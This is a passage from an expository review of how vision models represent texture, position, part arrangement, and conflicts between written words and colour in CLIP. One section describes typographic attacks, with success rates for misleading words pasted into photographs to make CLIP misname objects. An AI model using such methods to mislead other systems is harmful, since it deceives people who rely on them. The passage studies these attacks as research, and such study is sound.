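A network may prefer texture and still represent it differently from people. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, examined 12 CNNs with 5,640 photographs of textures that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as striped, scaly and blotchy. They computed Gram matrices from five layers of each network and used a program to group similar matrices into 47 clusters. The clusters gave at most about 2.7 bits of information about the human classes, roughly half of the 5.55 or so bits (log₂ 47) that perfect agreement would give.

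Deeper layers generally did better. CNNs that resembled the visual system more closely in other ways did not do detectably better. The correlation between a network's result and its Brain-Score, a set of tests of how well a network predicts brain activity and behaviour in object recognition, was −0.13 and not significant, though twelve networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship. The low figure of 2.7 bits may also reflect the Gram matrices and the clustering method, since another way of reading the same layers could recover more of the human classes.

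Vision transformers may come closer than CNNs to human texture perception. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026), 51 people looked at three textures for 200 milliseconds and picked the odd one out. The textures were photographs or one of three kinds of synthetic imitation, ranging from elaborate CNN-made images to simple patterns of black and white squares. People easily picked out the simple patterns but often confused the other three kinds of texture. The researchers then measured how similarly each network represented each pair of the four kinds. These similarities correlated strongly with people's answers for three transformers (CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT) but not for VGG-19, the only CNN tested.

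The researchers suggest that architecture explains the difference. But CLIP and DINOv2 were also trained on far larger image collections than VGG-19, and without a fixed list of object classes. With four kinds of texture, each correlation uses only six pairs, and all the textures in the human test came from one class, "braided". Every image in that test was grey, so it compares only how patterns are perceived without colour.

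Jiang and colleagues found a related difference with brain scans of eight people who had looked at photographs. They trained a simple model to predict each person's brain activity from a network's activations, then gave the network blurred or warped copies of the photographs. The predictions worsened less for transformers than for CNNs.

### Preference and reliance in the same network

A network can classify every conflicting image by texture and still be just as accurate when texture is removed. Suppose texture adds 4 points to the score of its class and shape adds 3. A cat with elephant skin gets 3 points for "cat" and 4 for "elephant", so the network answers "elephant" every time. An ordinary cat gets 7 points for "cat". Without its fur it still gets 3, which is enough if every other class scores lower. ResNet50's 77.9% rate of texture answers in conflicts is therefore compatible with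 its relative accuracy of 0.795 without texture, even though the titles of the two papers contradict each other.

Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both measure reliance, but they rank shape and texture differently, and their operations remove different mixtures of edges and fine detail. Much of the disagreement is about local shape. A whisker or the rim of a bottle counts as shape in tile-shuffling experiments, but style transfer can carry it over as part of the texture. The results conflict less on global shape. The standard ResNet50 kept 83% of its accuracy when shuffling large tiles destroyed the outline, and it seldom followed the object's overall shape in the cue-conflict images.

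The two designs do not offer a real comparison for colour, because style transfer moves colour together with texture. An image given the texture of an elephant's skin also takes on its grey, so an answer of "elephant" could depend on either. To measure a preference for colour, an experimenter would have to keep an object's shape and surface pattern but give it the colour of another class, such as a lemon coloured green like a lime. Tanaka and Presnell did something similar with people by showing them objects in the wrong colours.

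The nearest equivalent for networks is a second colour test by Burgert and colleagues, who randomly swapped the red, green and blue channels. Swapping red and blue, for example, turns a banana yellow of (230, 200, 50) into a light blue of (50, 200, 230). On everyday photographs, the networks' performance fell in much the same pattern as with greyscale. On the skin-lesion images, swapping the channels reduced performance more than removing colour did.

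## Position and the arrangement of parts

Shuffling the tiles of a photograph changes each part's position in the frame and its position relative to the other parts, and a network might depend on either. It is surprising that a CNN could depend on position in the frame, because it applies the same filters everywhere. If an object moves ten pixels to the right, the responses to it should shift by the same amount. Many CNNs then average each channel over the whole image before computing the class scores, and that average should not change when the object moves.

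### How the border marks position

This reasoning fails at the edge of the image. A filter three pixels wide needs a neighbour on each side, and the first pixel has none on its left. Most CNNs therefore surround the image, and the output of every layer, with a margin of zeros, a technique known as zero padding. Take a one-dimensional image of five pixels, all with the value 1, and the filter [1, 1, 1]. At the first pixel the sum is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and at the second it is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The whole output is

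2, 3, 3, 3, 2

The image was uniform, but the output differs at the ends. A second layer with the same filter and fresh zeros gives

5, 8, 9, 8, 5

Now the second pixel differs from the middle one too. The border's influence moves further inward with each layer. These numbers depend on the distance to the nearest end, but not on which end it is. A lopsided filter can distinguish the two ends. For example, [1, 1, 0] ignores the right-hand neighbour and gives 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, which marks only the left end.

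*Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) reports individual units that respond to padding, and argues that most networks trained with fixed padding, such as zeros, probably contain such units.

### Reading position out of trained networks

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether networks trained on ImageNet carry such marks. They kept the weights of VGG16 and ResNet-152 fixed and trained a small extra layer on the networks' activations. Its task was to produce a picture that gets steadily brighter from left to right, or from top to bottom, whatever the photograph contains. The extra layer had no padding, so it had no border marks of its own. The rank correlations between its output and the correct picture, on new photographs, were:

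| Input to the extra layer | Left to right | Top to bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels of the photograph | 0.012 | 0.131 |
| Activations of VGG16 | 0.742 | 0.816 |
| Activations of ResNet-152 | 0.933 | 0.951 |

The pixels alone give a little information about vertical position, perhaps because the sky is usually at the top. Image content can't explain the other figures, because the left-to-right correlation on plain white images was still 0.873 for VGG16 and 0.994 for ResNet-152.

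Position was also easier to recover from deeper layers, as expected if the marks spread inward. At five successive depths of VGG16, the left-to-right correlation rose from 0.101 to 0.344, 0.472, 0.610 and 0.657. Deeper layers usually have more channels, which could also help explain the rise, but the correlation still increased between the last two depths, which have the same number.

Two further tests point to the zeros as the source. When Islam and colleagues gave the extra layer only the pixels as input and added a margin of zeros, its correlation rose from 0.012 to 0.274, and doubling the margin's width raised it to 0.397. Removing the padding from VGG16 lowered the correlation from 0.742 to 0.381. The second test is weaker evidence because VGG16 was trained with padding, and removing it disturbs the network in other ways.

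These correlations show that the networks represent position, but not that their class scores depend on it. There is better evidence that networks rely on position in segmentation, where they label every pixel. A VGG16 trained for segmentation reached a mean IoU of 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without it. In a larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found that position information helps in some tasks and does harm in others.

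### Position as a shortcut

A CNN can classify by position even if it has only one filter. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed the same patch in the top left or the bottom right of an image. A network with a single 5 by 5 filter, followed by the maximum over all places, learned to tell the two apart perfectly. The filter [0, 0, 1] shows how this is possible. It copies each pixel's value one place to the left, so a single bright pixel at the right end of a row stays in the output and the maximum is 1. If the bright pixel is at the left end, it falls outside the output and the maximum is 0.

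Kayhan and van Gemert tested how far from the image border a network can still detect position. They shrank ImageNet photographs to 56 by 56 pixels, put each in one of two corners of a black square and added black borders of increasing width. ResNet-18 could still tell the corners apart with a border of 128 pixels, and no point in an ordinary 224 by 224 pixel photograph is more than 112 pixels from an edge. Filters trained on ImageNet also worked further from the border than random filters did, although ImageNet training doesn't require a network to locate objects.

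They then set position against another cue. The images showed a red and a green block on black, and the correct class depended only on which block was on the left. In training, however, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. Position was thus a potential shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in training but fails when conditions change. One test set kept this link and the other reversed it:

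| Treatment of the border | Link kept | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrapping round to the opposite side | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider margin of zeros ("full") | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the network with ordinary zero padding nearly always followed position rather than the order of the colours. The full margin is wide enough for every filter weight to pass over every pixel, so no object can drop out of the output.

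The result without padding and the conclusion of Islam, Kowal and colleagues that networks without padding do not encode position can both hold, because the two experiments measure different things. Without padding, the filter [1, 1, 1] turns five ones into 3, 3, 3, so the output for a uniform image contains no information about position. But the filter [0, 0, 1] never applies its only non-zero weight to the first two pixels, so an object there still vanishes. Removing the zero padding therefore removes the marks on the background, but objects are still treated differently depending on where they are.

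The shortcut was perfect by design in the red and green images, but it is much weaker in ordinary photographs. Kayhan and van Gemert trained several networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on shifted photographs. The full margin raised the accuracy of ResNet-34 from 82.1% to 85.7%, but that of ResNet-101 only from 87.0% to 87.8%. With 50 training photographs for each of the 1,000 classes, it raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 26.4% to 31.1%, but it made little difference with the full training set. Position therefore seems to mislead a classifier mainly when examples are scarce. It can also be a useful cue, since sofas, for example, tend to be at the bottom of photographs.

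### A blind spot for traffic lights

Padding can also cause errors unrelated to any regularity in the training photographs. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, investigated a CNN that found a traffic light in one frame of a road scene and missed it in the next, although the light had moved only slightly. They gave the network an input of zeros and examined the average activation in each layer. The second layer was uniform except for a border one pixel wide. In later layers the border thickened into lines, which eventually spread inward and formed a horizontal band where the network tended to predict "background". A clearly visible traffic light inside the band scored 7%. Moving the image up or down until the light left the band produced a high score.

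Part of the problem is that the padding often acts on only two sides. Consider a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time over a row of six pixels, with one zero added at each end. It covers positions 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7 of the padded row and never reaches the zero at position 8. A row of seven pixels has nine positions after padding, and the filter reaches both zeros. Standard ResNets halve the image five times, so the padding acts equally on both sides throughout only if the image width is one more than a multiple of 32. A width of 225 meets this condition, but the usual 224 makes the padding uneven at every halving. Retraining five networks at 225 pixels, with no additional image content, raised their ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

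Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that uneven padding may partly explain why position can be recovered from CNNs. It can't be the whole explanation, because Islam and colleagues recovered position from VGG16, which downsamples without padding and has no such unevenness at 224 pixels. They found a higher correlation for ResNet-152, which would fit a contribution from uneven padding, though the two networks differ in many other ways.

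Filling the margin with mirrored values from inside the image largely removed the lines. After the traffic-light detector was retrained with this change, its average precision, a summary of how reliably it finds lights, rose from 49.6% to 57%. A detection counted as correct only if it overlapped the true location by at least half.

### Position in vision transformers

A vision transformer needs no border effect, because its designers supply position directly. Without a position code, the exchange of information between patches would not depend on their order, and a shuffled image would give the same result. In the original design, the network adds a list of numbers for each place to the list for the patch's content:

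input for patch i = content(i) + position(i)

Newer models often use rotary encoding (RoPE) instead. When two patches exchange information, the network compares a list of numbers from each, and RoPE first rotates pairs of these numbers by an angle proportional to the patch's position. For patches at positions m and n, the comparison depends on the difference between their angles, (m − n)θ, and therefore on the patches' relative position rather than on their place in the frame.

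Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO saw*, examined how much information about position remains in the final output of such models. They used 100 microscope images of materials, which have no top or bottom, so that skies and horizons could not influence the result. They fitted a linear formula that predicts a patch's position from its activations, using a small sample of patches from each image, and tested it on the remaining patches. For DINOv2, a transformer trained on photographs without labels, the formula explained at least 80% of the variation in position. Some channels were almost pure gradients across the frame, whatever the image contained.

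The strength of the signal depended on how the model was trained. It was also strong in DINOv3, despite its rotary encoding, and in a transformer trained to reconstruct missing parts of images. It was much weaker in CLIP, in the related EVA02 and in DeiT, which was trained on class labels. When researchers use these activations to separate materials in a microscope image, a strong signal can give two identical grains different labels because one is on the left. Pawlowsky and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining DINOv2 and DINOv3 with a position encoding whose only effect is to weaken the exchange between distant patches. The retrained models largely kept their performance on standard segmentation tests.

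### Classifying without any arrangement

The place of an object in the frame is a separate matter from the arrangement of its parts. A cat has its ears above its eyes wherever it sits. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed how far a classifier can get without the arrangement. Their BagNets average the evidence for each class over many small, overlapping patches:

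s(k) = (1/N) Σ sₚ(k)

Here sₚ(k) is the evidence for class k from patch p, and N is the number of patches. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so patches showing an ear, an eye and a paw contribute the same amount wherever they are in the image. The only exception is near the border, where padding affects the patches.

| Patch width | Share of a 224-pixel image | ImageNet accuracy |
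|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 0.2% | 41.4% |
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | 55.1% |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 61.3% |

The BagNet with 33-pixel patches had the right class among its top five answers for 87.6% of photographs, and the one with 17-pixel patches matched AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet50 gets about 76% right with its first answer. The largest BagNet keeps about four fifths of that accuracy without any information about how the patches fit together.

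Brendel and Bethge took this as a sign that modern CNNs improve on older bag-of-features methods mostly through better tuning rather than a different strategy. The BagNets show that a bag-of-features strategy can classify ImageNet fairly well, but not that ResNet50 uses one. Tile shuffling can't settle whether it does, because shuffling also damages patches that lie across the cuts, so a bag-of-patches classifier would lose accuracy too. With a three-by-three grid of 75-pixel tiles, only 129 of the 193 possible positions along each side keep a 33-pixel patch within one tile, so about 55% of such patches contain a cut.

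### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

A better test would arrange the same pieces in two ways, each with a correct answer. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, which uses pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

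A diffusion model generated the pairs of images by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the model estimated the noise twice, once for the image with its pieces in the first order, using a description of one animal, and once for the image with its pieces rearranged, using a description of the other. The program then put the second estimate back into the first order and combined the two estimates, so that every piece came to suit both animals. All the images imitate black paint on a grey background, so colour and texture provide few cues for telling the animals apart.

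The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a model names both animals correctly, choosing from nine. By chance this happens in (1/9)², or 1.2%, of pairs. Scoring pairs matters because a model that responded only to the pieces would give the same answer twice. If it said "wolf" both times, it would get half the images right but no pairs. The main set had 72 pairs, and the scores of some of the 86 models were:

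| Model | Training | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 / 17 / 33 pixels | ImageNet labels | 2.8% / 1.4% / 5.5% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with text | 77.8% |

The best models scored nearly as well as people who saw each image for 750 milliseconds. ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a model solves anagrams. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, scores 75.0% on ImageNet, slightly below the 76.4% of the ViT trained on labels, but it solves more than three times as many anagrams. When Doshi and colleagues repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, the ranking hardly changed (r = 0.99).

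A preference for shape in cue-conflict images is a separate ability. Training on repainted photographs greatly increased that preference but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Such training evidently discourages the use of texture without teaching a network how the parts of an object fit together.

The BagNets also served as a control. Rearranging the pieces creates new patterns at the seams between them, and a network might recognise the animal from these patterns alone. BagNet patches can lie across a seam, but all three BagNets scored close to chance, so very small seam patterns are an unlikely explanation. The control is weaker evidence against larger patterns, because the pieces are 64 pixels wide and a network could combine two or three neighbouring ones. It would then use far more of the image than a 33-pixel patch covers, without representing the whole animal.

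### From pieces to whole animals

Doshi and colleagues also looked for the depth at which arrangement begins to matter. They compared activations for three kinds of image pair: the same pieces forming different animals, different pieces forming the same animal, and different pieces forming different animals. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, images made of the same pieces were the most alike. Just past the middle of the network, images of the same animal began to become more alike, and by the last layers sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet50, images made of the same pieces were the most alike in every layer.

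A second experiment limited the exchange of information between patches in DINOv2. In one layer at a time, each patch could draw only on patches up to one or two steps away. This lowered the anagram score sharply in the middle layers and much less in the early and late ones. Blocking only the nearby patches had little effect. The ViT trained on labels depended less on distant exchange. However, the restriction also blocked some exchange within a single piece of the anagram, because DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide and more than four fit across a piece.

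How a transformer encodes position also matters. Versions of ViT-B/16 with rotary encoding scored about 51%, compared with 23.6% for the standard version, which learns a separate code for each position. Rotary encoding captures the distance between patches, so it is better suited to representing how parts are arranged, but the comparison isolates this factor only if the versions were otherwise trained alike.

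### What "using layout" can mean

An atlas image that resembles a printed page suggests that InceptionV1 recognises menus and crosswords by their layout, which could include the page's position in the frame. CNNs with zero padding do represent absolute position, but they seem to rely on it only slightly in ImageNet classification. Feature visualisation is also badly suited to showing whether a unit depends on position. The method usually targets a whole channel and keeps shifting the image, so a unit that responded only near the top of the frame could have much the same picture as one that responded everywhere.

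Layout could also mean how parts are arranged relative to each other, such as a column of prices to the right of the dishes. The anagram results are evidence that DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP can use this kind of layout, but only weak evidence that CNNs and standard transformers trained on ImageNet labels can. This ability does not require a strong signal for absolute position in a model's output. That signal was strong in DINOv2 but weak in the EVA02 family, which includes the high-scoring EVA-CLIP.

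A simpler explanation is that InceptionV1 treats the page as a texture, as it may treat lettering. A few lines of small print or the corners of crossword squares fit into a 33-pixel patch, and a BagNet could use them without information about the rest of the page. The low scores of similar CNNs make this plausible, but Doshi and colleagues did not test InceptionV1, and their images showed only animals.

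## Written words against colour in vision-language models

Unlike InceptionV1, CLIP has learned to link written words to their meanings, and some of its units respond both to a thing and to its written name. When the lettering in an image conflicts with a colour, CLIP's output usually matches the lettering.

### Units that respond to a thing and its name

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described such units in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They examined the last convolutional layer of several CLIP models, mainly a mid-sized one whose image network is a CNN. For each unit, they looked at feature visualisations and dataset examples, and rendered English words as images to find which ones activated it most.

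One unit in CLIP responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings of the character and to the written word "spider". A person detector in InceptionV1 responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawings or text. The researchers call CLIP's units multimodal, after human brain neurons that neuroscientists described in 2005. One of those neurons responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to drawings of her and to her name.

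CLIP has multimodal units for colours too. One responds to the colour yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". These words can therefore activate it even in black letters on white paper, though a researcher who had seen only its response to yellow things might label it a colour unit.

Some units respond to spelling instead of meaning. One responds to words ending in "-ing", including rotated text and text in different font sizes. Its activation falls as the number of letters that would have to change to produce that ending rises. Goh and colleagues suspect such units help CLIP represent words it cannot fully read. They also judged 76% of a sample of 50 units interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and 6% had no clear interpretation.

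For units that respond to several kinds of things, the researchers developed faceted feature visualisation, which steers the image towards a theme such as text, logos or faces. They collect images of the theme and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to distinguish them from ordinary images on the basis of activations in an earlier layer. The program then maximises

f(g(x)) + wᵀ[g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))]

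where g(x) is the list of activations in the earlier layer, f computes the unit's activation from them, w contains the weights of the probe, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term is the usual objective. The second rewards earlier activations that are typical of the theme and also contribute to the unit. If an earlier channel responds to lettering but has no effect on the unit, its entry in the gradient ∇f is zero and the program gains nothing by activating it.

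Lettering in a picture made with the text theme is weak evidence that the unit mainly responds to text, because the researcher steered the image towards text. The test with rendered words is more informative because it measures the unit's response to images that the optimisation did not produce.

Rendered words also show that CLIP represents more than the shapes of letters. Goh and colleagues recorded CLIP's activations for an image of each word and subtracted the average over many words to remove what all images of black text on white have in common. The words closest to "France" included "French", "Francis" and "Paris", and those closest to "xbox" included "Nintendo" and "Playstation". "Francis" is spelled like "France", but "Nintendo" is spelled too differently from "xbox" for anything but meaning to explain their closeness. The researchers found no such link to meaning for words in non-Latin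 scripts, although CLIP recognised the scripts. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, 2023) reports multimodal units outside CLIP too, in a language model that learned from text alone.

### Typographic attacks

If a unit responds to both an object and its written name, the name can activate the unit even when the object is absent. A typographic attack puts a misleading word in a picture to make a model misname what it shows. Goh and colleagues first did this by hand, sticking wrong labels on household items, and then measured how often the attack worked on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

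The classifier is a linear probe trained on the output of CLIP's image network to predict the ImageNet classes. One of CLIP's units responds to waste containers and to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". In training, photographs of bins give this unit a positive weight for the class "waste container". The same weight applies when lettering activates the unit, so the word raises the score just as a bin would.

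The program wrote the attack text at the same eight places in every photograph. An attack succeeded only if it changed the classifier's top answer to the target class. Without any attack, the classifier was right 74.2% of the time.

| Target class | Text added | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
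| Siamese cat | meow | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks reached 97%. The researchers chose texts that looked effective, based on the responses of individual units or a search through the class names, so the words are not typical. Eight copies are also more text than most objects have on them. But the attacks left more than 90% of the pixels unchanged, so the object's outline, fur and colours were still mostly visible. In one example, adding eight copies of "pizza" to a photograph of a chihuahua raised the probability of "pizza" to 83.7% and lowered that of "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5%. Written text can therefore outweigh shape and texture as well as colour.

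In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Noever (2021) wrote "bee" on a picture of an apple, and CLIP gave "bee" a probability of over 98%. A small "bike" on a picture of a Model T car lowered CLIP's confidence but did not change its top answer, while a larger "mountain bike" did. In another picture, a label worked in black letters but not in red. When they filled the letters of the word "alphabet" with images of a spider's web, CLIP answered "spider web". Each result comes from a single picture, so these examples suggest that size and legibility matter but do not show how often.

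### The Stroop effect in people

A colour word printed in ink of a different colour is the simplest conflict between a word and a colour. In 1935 the psychologist John Ridley Stroop asked students to name the ink colours of 100 such words. They took 110 seconds on average, compared with 63 seconds for 100 coloured squares, a delay of almost half a second per item. Stroop told them to correct any mistakes, so they could still name the ink colours despite the interference.

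Ink colour interfered much less with reading words than words did with naming ink colours. In a separate experiment, people read 100 colour words aloud in 41 seconds when the ink was black and in 43 seconds when it was a conflicting colour. People have practised reading so much that they can hardly suppress it, whereas naming a colour takes more effort.

CLIP performs the same computation on every image, so interference between a written word and its colour can't slow it down and can only affect its answers. Goh and colleagues tested for this by having CLIP match images of colour words to the phrase "my favorite word, written in the color", followed by each possible colour. They report a very high error rate but give no figure.

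### How CLIP names colours

Errors on Stroop images would mean little if CLIP could not name colours at all. *Color in Visual-Language Models* therefore begins with images that contain no text, only one plain shape on a plain background. The researchers made 440,000 of them with eight shapes and eleven colours. They then compared each image with phrases about the colour of either the object or the background. The percentages of correct answers depended on whether black, white or grey was involved:

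| Image | Asked about the object | Asked about the background |
|---|---|---|
| Two other colours, such as red on green | 83.4% | 81.3% |
| Two of black, white and grey | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| Another colour on black, white or grey | 92.9% | 5.5% |
| Black, white or grey on another colour | 0.2% | nearly 100% |

CLIP names colours such as red and green well and usually connects them with the right part of the image. But in the last two rows, it nearly always gives the brighter hue, whichever part the phrase mentions. The researchers suggest that black, white and grey are so common as backgrounds in photographs that CLIP hardly learns to treat them as colours.

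The Stroop test used the same eleven colour names in conflicting inks and varied the font, size and position of the words. On a white background, CLIP gave the written colour for 81.1% of the images, the ink colour for 16.7% and some other colour for 2.2%. When it did not give the written colour, it gave the ink colour in 16.7 / (16.7 + 2.2) = 88% of cases, although nine other colours were available. CLIP evidently represents the ink colour but ranks the written word higher.

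With a coloured background, CLIP has a third possible answer. It gave the ink colour for 2.35% of these images, the written colour for 59.5% and the background colour for 38.0%. Across five phrases, including the one from the earlier test by Goh and colleagues, CLIP never gave the ink colour for more than 2.35% of the images. Even when the phrase was about the background, CLIP gave the written colour for 59.6% of the images and the background colour for only 38.6%. The written word therefore also interferes with naming a large area of colour that CLIP usually names correctly when there is no text.

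Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, tested CLIP with a vision transformer as its image network. They printed ten colour words in each of ten inks, which gave 10 matching and 90 conflicting images. For every image they scored two sets of phrases separately, one about the word ("The text says red") and one about the ink ("The text is written in red color"). The score is the cosine similarity

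s(I, T) = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖)

where f(I) is the list of numbers for the image, called its embedding, and g(T) is the embedding of the phrase.

On the conflicting images, CLIP identified the word in 97.8% of cases and the ink colour in 20.0%. SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same type, identified the word in 100% and the ink colour in 5.6%. Neither model made any errors on the matching images. On a larger set of 23,338 images with varied backgrounds and brightness, CLIP identified the word in 99.5% and the ink colour in 15.9%.

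As in people, the word interferes with the colour much more than the reverse, but the tasks are only loosely comparable. A person can understand an instruction to ignore the word, whereas CLIP only turns a phrase into a list of numbers to compare with the image. Because the phrase "written in red color" contains the word "red", CLIP's training could lead it to match the phrase to an image of that word as well as to something red.

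### Illegible and meaningless words

If legible text causes the errors, CLIP should name the ink colour more accurately when the text is harder to read. Teker and colleagues tested this by reducing the contrast between the letters and the background. When the word and the ink conflicted, the share of answers naming the ink colour rose from 12.2% at high contrast to 16.7% at medium and 32.2% at low contrast. It reached 100% when the letters were indistinguishable from the background. The image in that last condition was presumably a plain coloured square, so the result confirms that CLIP can name the colour, but not that it can do so when a word is present.

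Font size also affected the answers, with the share of ink answers rising from 3% for the smallest letters to 26% for the largest, which were too big to fit in the image. These figures exclude the ten matching images, which the appendix's font table apparently counts as both word and ink answers, since the two percentages in each row add up to 110. Larger letters also contain more colour, so legibility may not explain the whole increase. Letter size made almost no difference for SigLIP-2.

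In a second control, the researchers replaced the colour words with meaningless strings such as "GRIV", and CLIP gave the ink colour for about 78% of 500 images. In another test, they printed the invented word "zarp" in all ten inks and added "zarp" to the list of possible answers. CLIP chose "zarp" every time.

The first result appears to show that the meaning of a word causes the interference, and the second that any string will do. They can both follow from one simple rule. Suppose a possible answer gets 3 points if it matches the lettering and 1 point if it matches the ink:

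| Image | Points | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "RED" in blue ink | red 3, blue 1 | red |
| "GRIV" in blue ink | blue 1 | blue |
| "zarp" in blue ink, with "zarp" as an option | zarp 3, blue 1 | zarp |
| Plain blue | blue 1 | blue |

The points are invented, and real scores vary enough that CLIP sometimes picks the ink colour over the written word. But the rule explains why "GRIV" did not interfere. CLIP follows the lettering when an answer on the list matches it and otherwise uses the colour, and no answer matched "GRIV".

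The "zarp" test shows that a written word can determine a model's answer even if it has no meaning, but meaning can still contribute. The yellow unit responds to "banana", and the word "meow" can make a model classify a photograph as a Siamese cat, although "meow" is not part of the class name. Printing "banana" in blue ink and offering only colour names as answers would show how much meaning interferes by itself.

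In more realistic pictures, colour sometimes outweighs text. Teker and colleagues used an image generator to produce signs and icons, and compared each one with a phrase about its text and another about its colour. For a green stop sign, CLIP scored the colour phrase higher, by 0.83 to 0.17. For a red exit sign, it scored the text phrase higher, by 0.99 to 0.001. The researchers attribute such differences to how prominent the text and colour are, but they report only a few examples.

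### Text and colour units at different depths

*Color in Visual-Language Models* also looks for an explanation in CLIP's units. Using the images on which each unit is most active, the researchers calculated how much of its total activation comes from images with a given colour label c:

f(c) = Σ activations for images with label c / Σ activations for all these images

The label can refer to the ink, the background or the written word. This allowed them to sort the units into five types:

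- Colour units respond to one colour, in the ink or the background.
- Any-word units respond to text, whatever it spells.
- Colour-word units respond to one written colour name in any ink.
- Multimodal colour units respond to a colour in all three forms.
- The remaining units respond to the Stroop images with less than half of the highest activation they reach on ImageNet photographs.

Many units in the early layers respond to black, white or grey, and another large group responds to other colours. The black, white and grey units carry the basic shapes and fine detail of the letters. Deeper layers contain more colour-word units, as the network combines strokes into letters and letters into words. Multimodal colour units are less common than text units. The researchers found them in relatively early layers and suggest this is because colour is a simple property.

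That last finding needs more checking. Of the eleven colour names, only "red" contains the letter d, so a unit that responded to d alone would look like a detector for the word "red". An early unit covers a small part of the image and could well respond to a letter or a fragment of one. If it also responded to red ink and red backgrounds, it would count as multimodal without representing the whole word. Testing it with words such as "bed" or "road" would help to show whether it responds to the letter or the word.

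The researchers also used the greyscale test described earlier to show that CLIP has slightly fewer colour-selective units than object classifiers. They attribute the difference to the order of training. They say OpenAI trained CLIP's image network first on ImageNet and then on captioned images, and that the second stage may have turned colour units into units that respond to patterns in text.

This explanation is mistaken because CLIP's image network did not start from ImageNet weights. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) state in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that they trained CLIP from scratch, so there were no ImageNet colour units for the captions to convert. Learning to read may still leave fewer units for colour, but showing this would require comparing networks that differ only in whether their training images contain text. Random colour changes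 during training cannot be the reason either, because the only random change Radford and colleagues made to the images was cropping.

*Color in Visual-Language Models* also reports that the hues preferred by CLIP's units closely match the distribution of hues in ImageNet (r = 0.965), and presents this as a sign that the original colour units survived. But the researchers measured these hues on ImageNet patches, which would tend to have ImageNet's colours whatever data CLIP had learned from.

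### Words and inks in the embedding

CLIP's answer depends on the final embedding. Teker and colleagues compared the embeddings of the 90 conflicting images with those of colour names without any surrounding phrase. In 87 cases, the image was closer to the written colour than to the ink colour.

They then measured how much words and colours separate images from one another. For any two images i and j, the dissimilarity is

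R(i, j) = 1 − eᵢ · eⱼ / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖eⱼ‖)

where eᵢ and eⱼ are their embeddings. It is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction. The researchers calculated a ten-by-ten matrix of dissimilarities for plain coloured images, one for words in grey and one for words in coloured ink. Subtracting these gives

ΔWord = R(coloured words) − R(plain colours)

ΔInk = R(coloured words) − R(grey words)

ΔWord is meant to measure what a word adds to a colour, and a second measure is meant to capture what a colour adds to a word. ΔWord values were clearly larger, and Teker and colleagues conclude that words are more prominent than colours in the embedding.

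The matrix for coloured words appears in both formulas, however, so it cancels out when they are compared:

ΔWord − ΔInk = R(grey words) − R(plain colours)

If the dissimilarity of two images is 0.40 as coloured words, 0.15 as plain colours and 0.30 as grey words, ΔWord is 0.25 and ΔInk is 0.10. The difference between ΔWord and ΔInk is 0.15, which is the grey-word value minus the plain-colour value, so the comparison shows that CLIP separates different grey words more than different plain colours. This is consistent with words being more prominent, but it does not measure how the two cues compete within one image.

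Steering is a more direct test. Teker and colleagues edited an image's embedding to see whether they could change the colour or the word it represents. For each word and each ink, they averaged the embeddings of the images that contained it and kept only the entries that varied little between those images. To change a source concept, such as red, into a target concept, such as blue, they calculated

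E′ = E − μ(source) + μ(target)

where E is the original embedding and μ is the average for a concept. The edit succeeded if E′ was closer to the phrase for the target than to the phrase for the source.

| What the edit changed | Success rate | Average margin in favour of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ink | 36.7% | −0.002 |
| Word | 100% | +0.093 |
| Both | 100% | +0.117 |

The word edits were also about twice as long as the ink edits (6.36 compared with 2.99), and the edits for different inks pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.79. Strengthening the ink edits did not help, and changing the phrases raised the edits' success rate to at most 41.1%.

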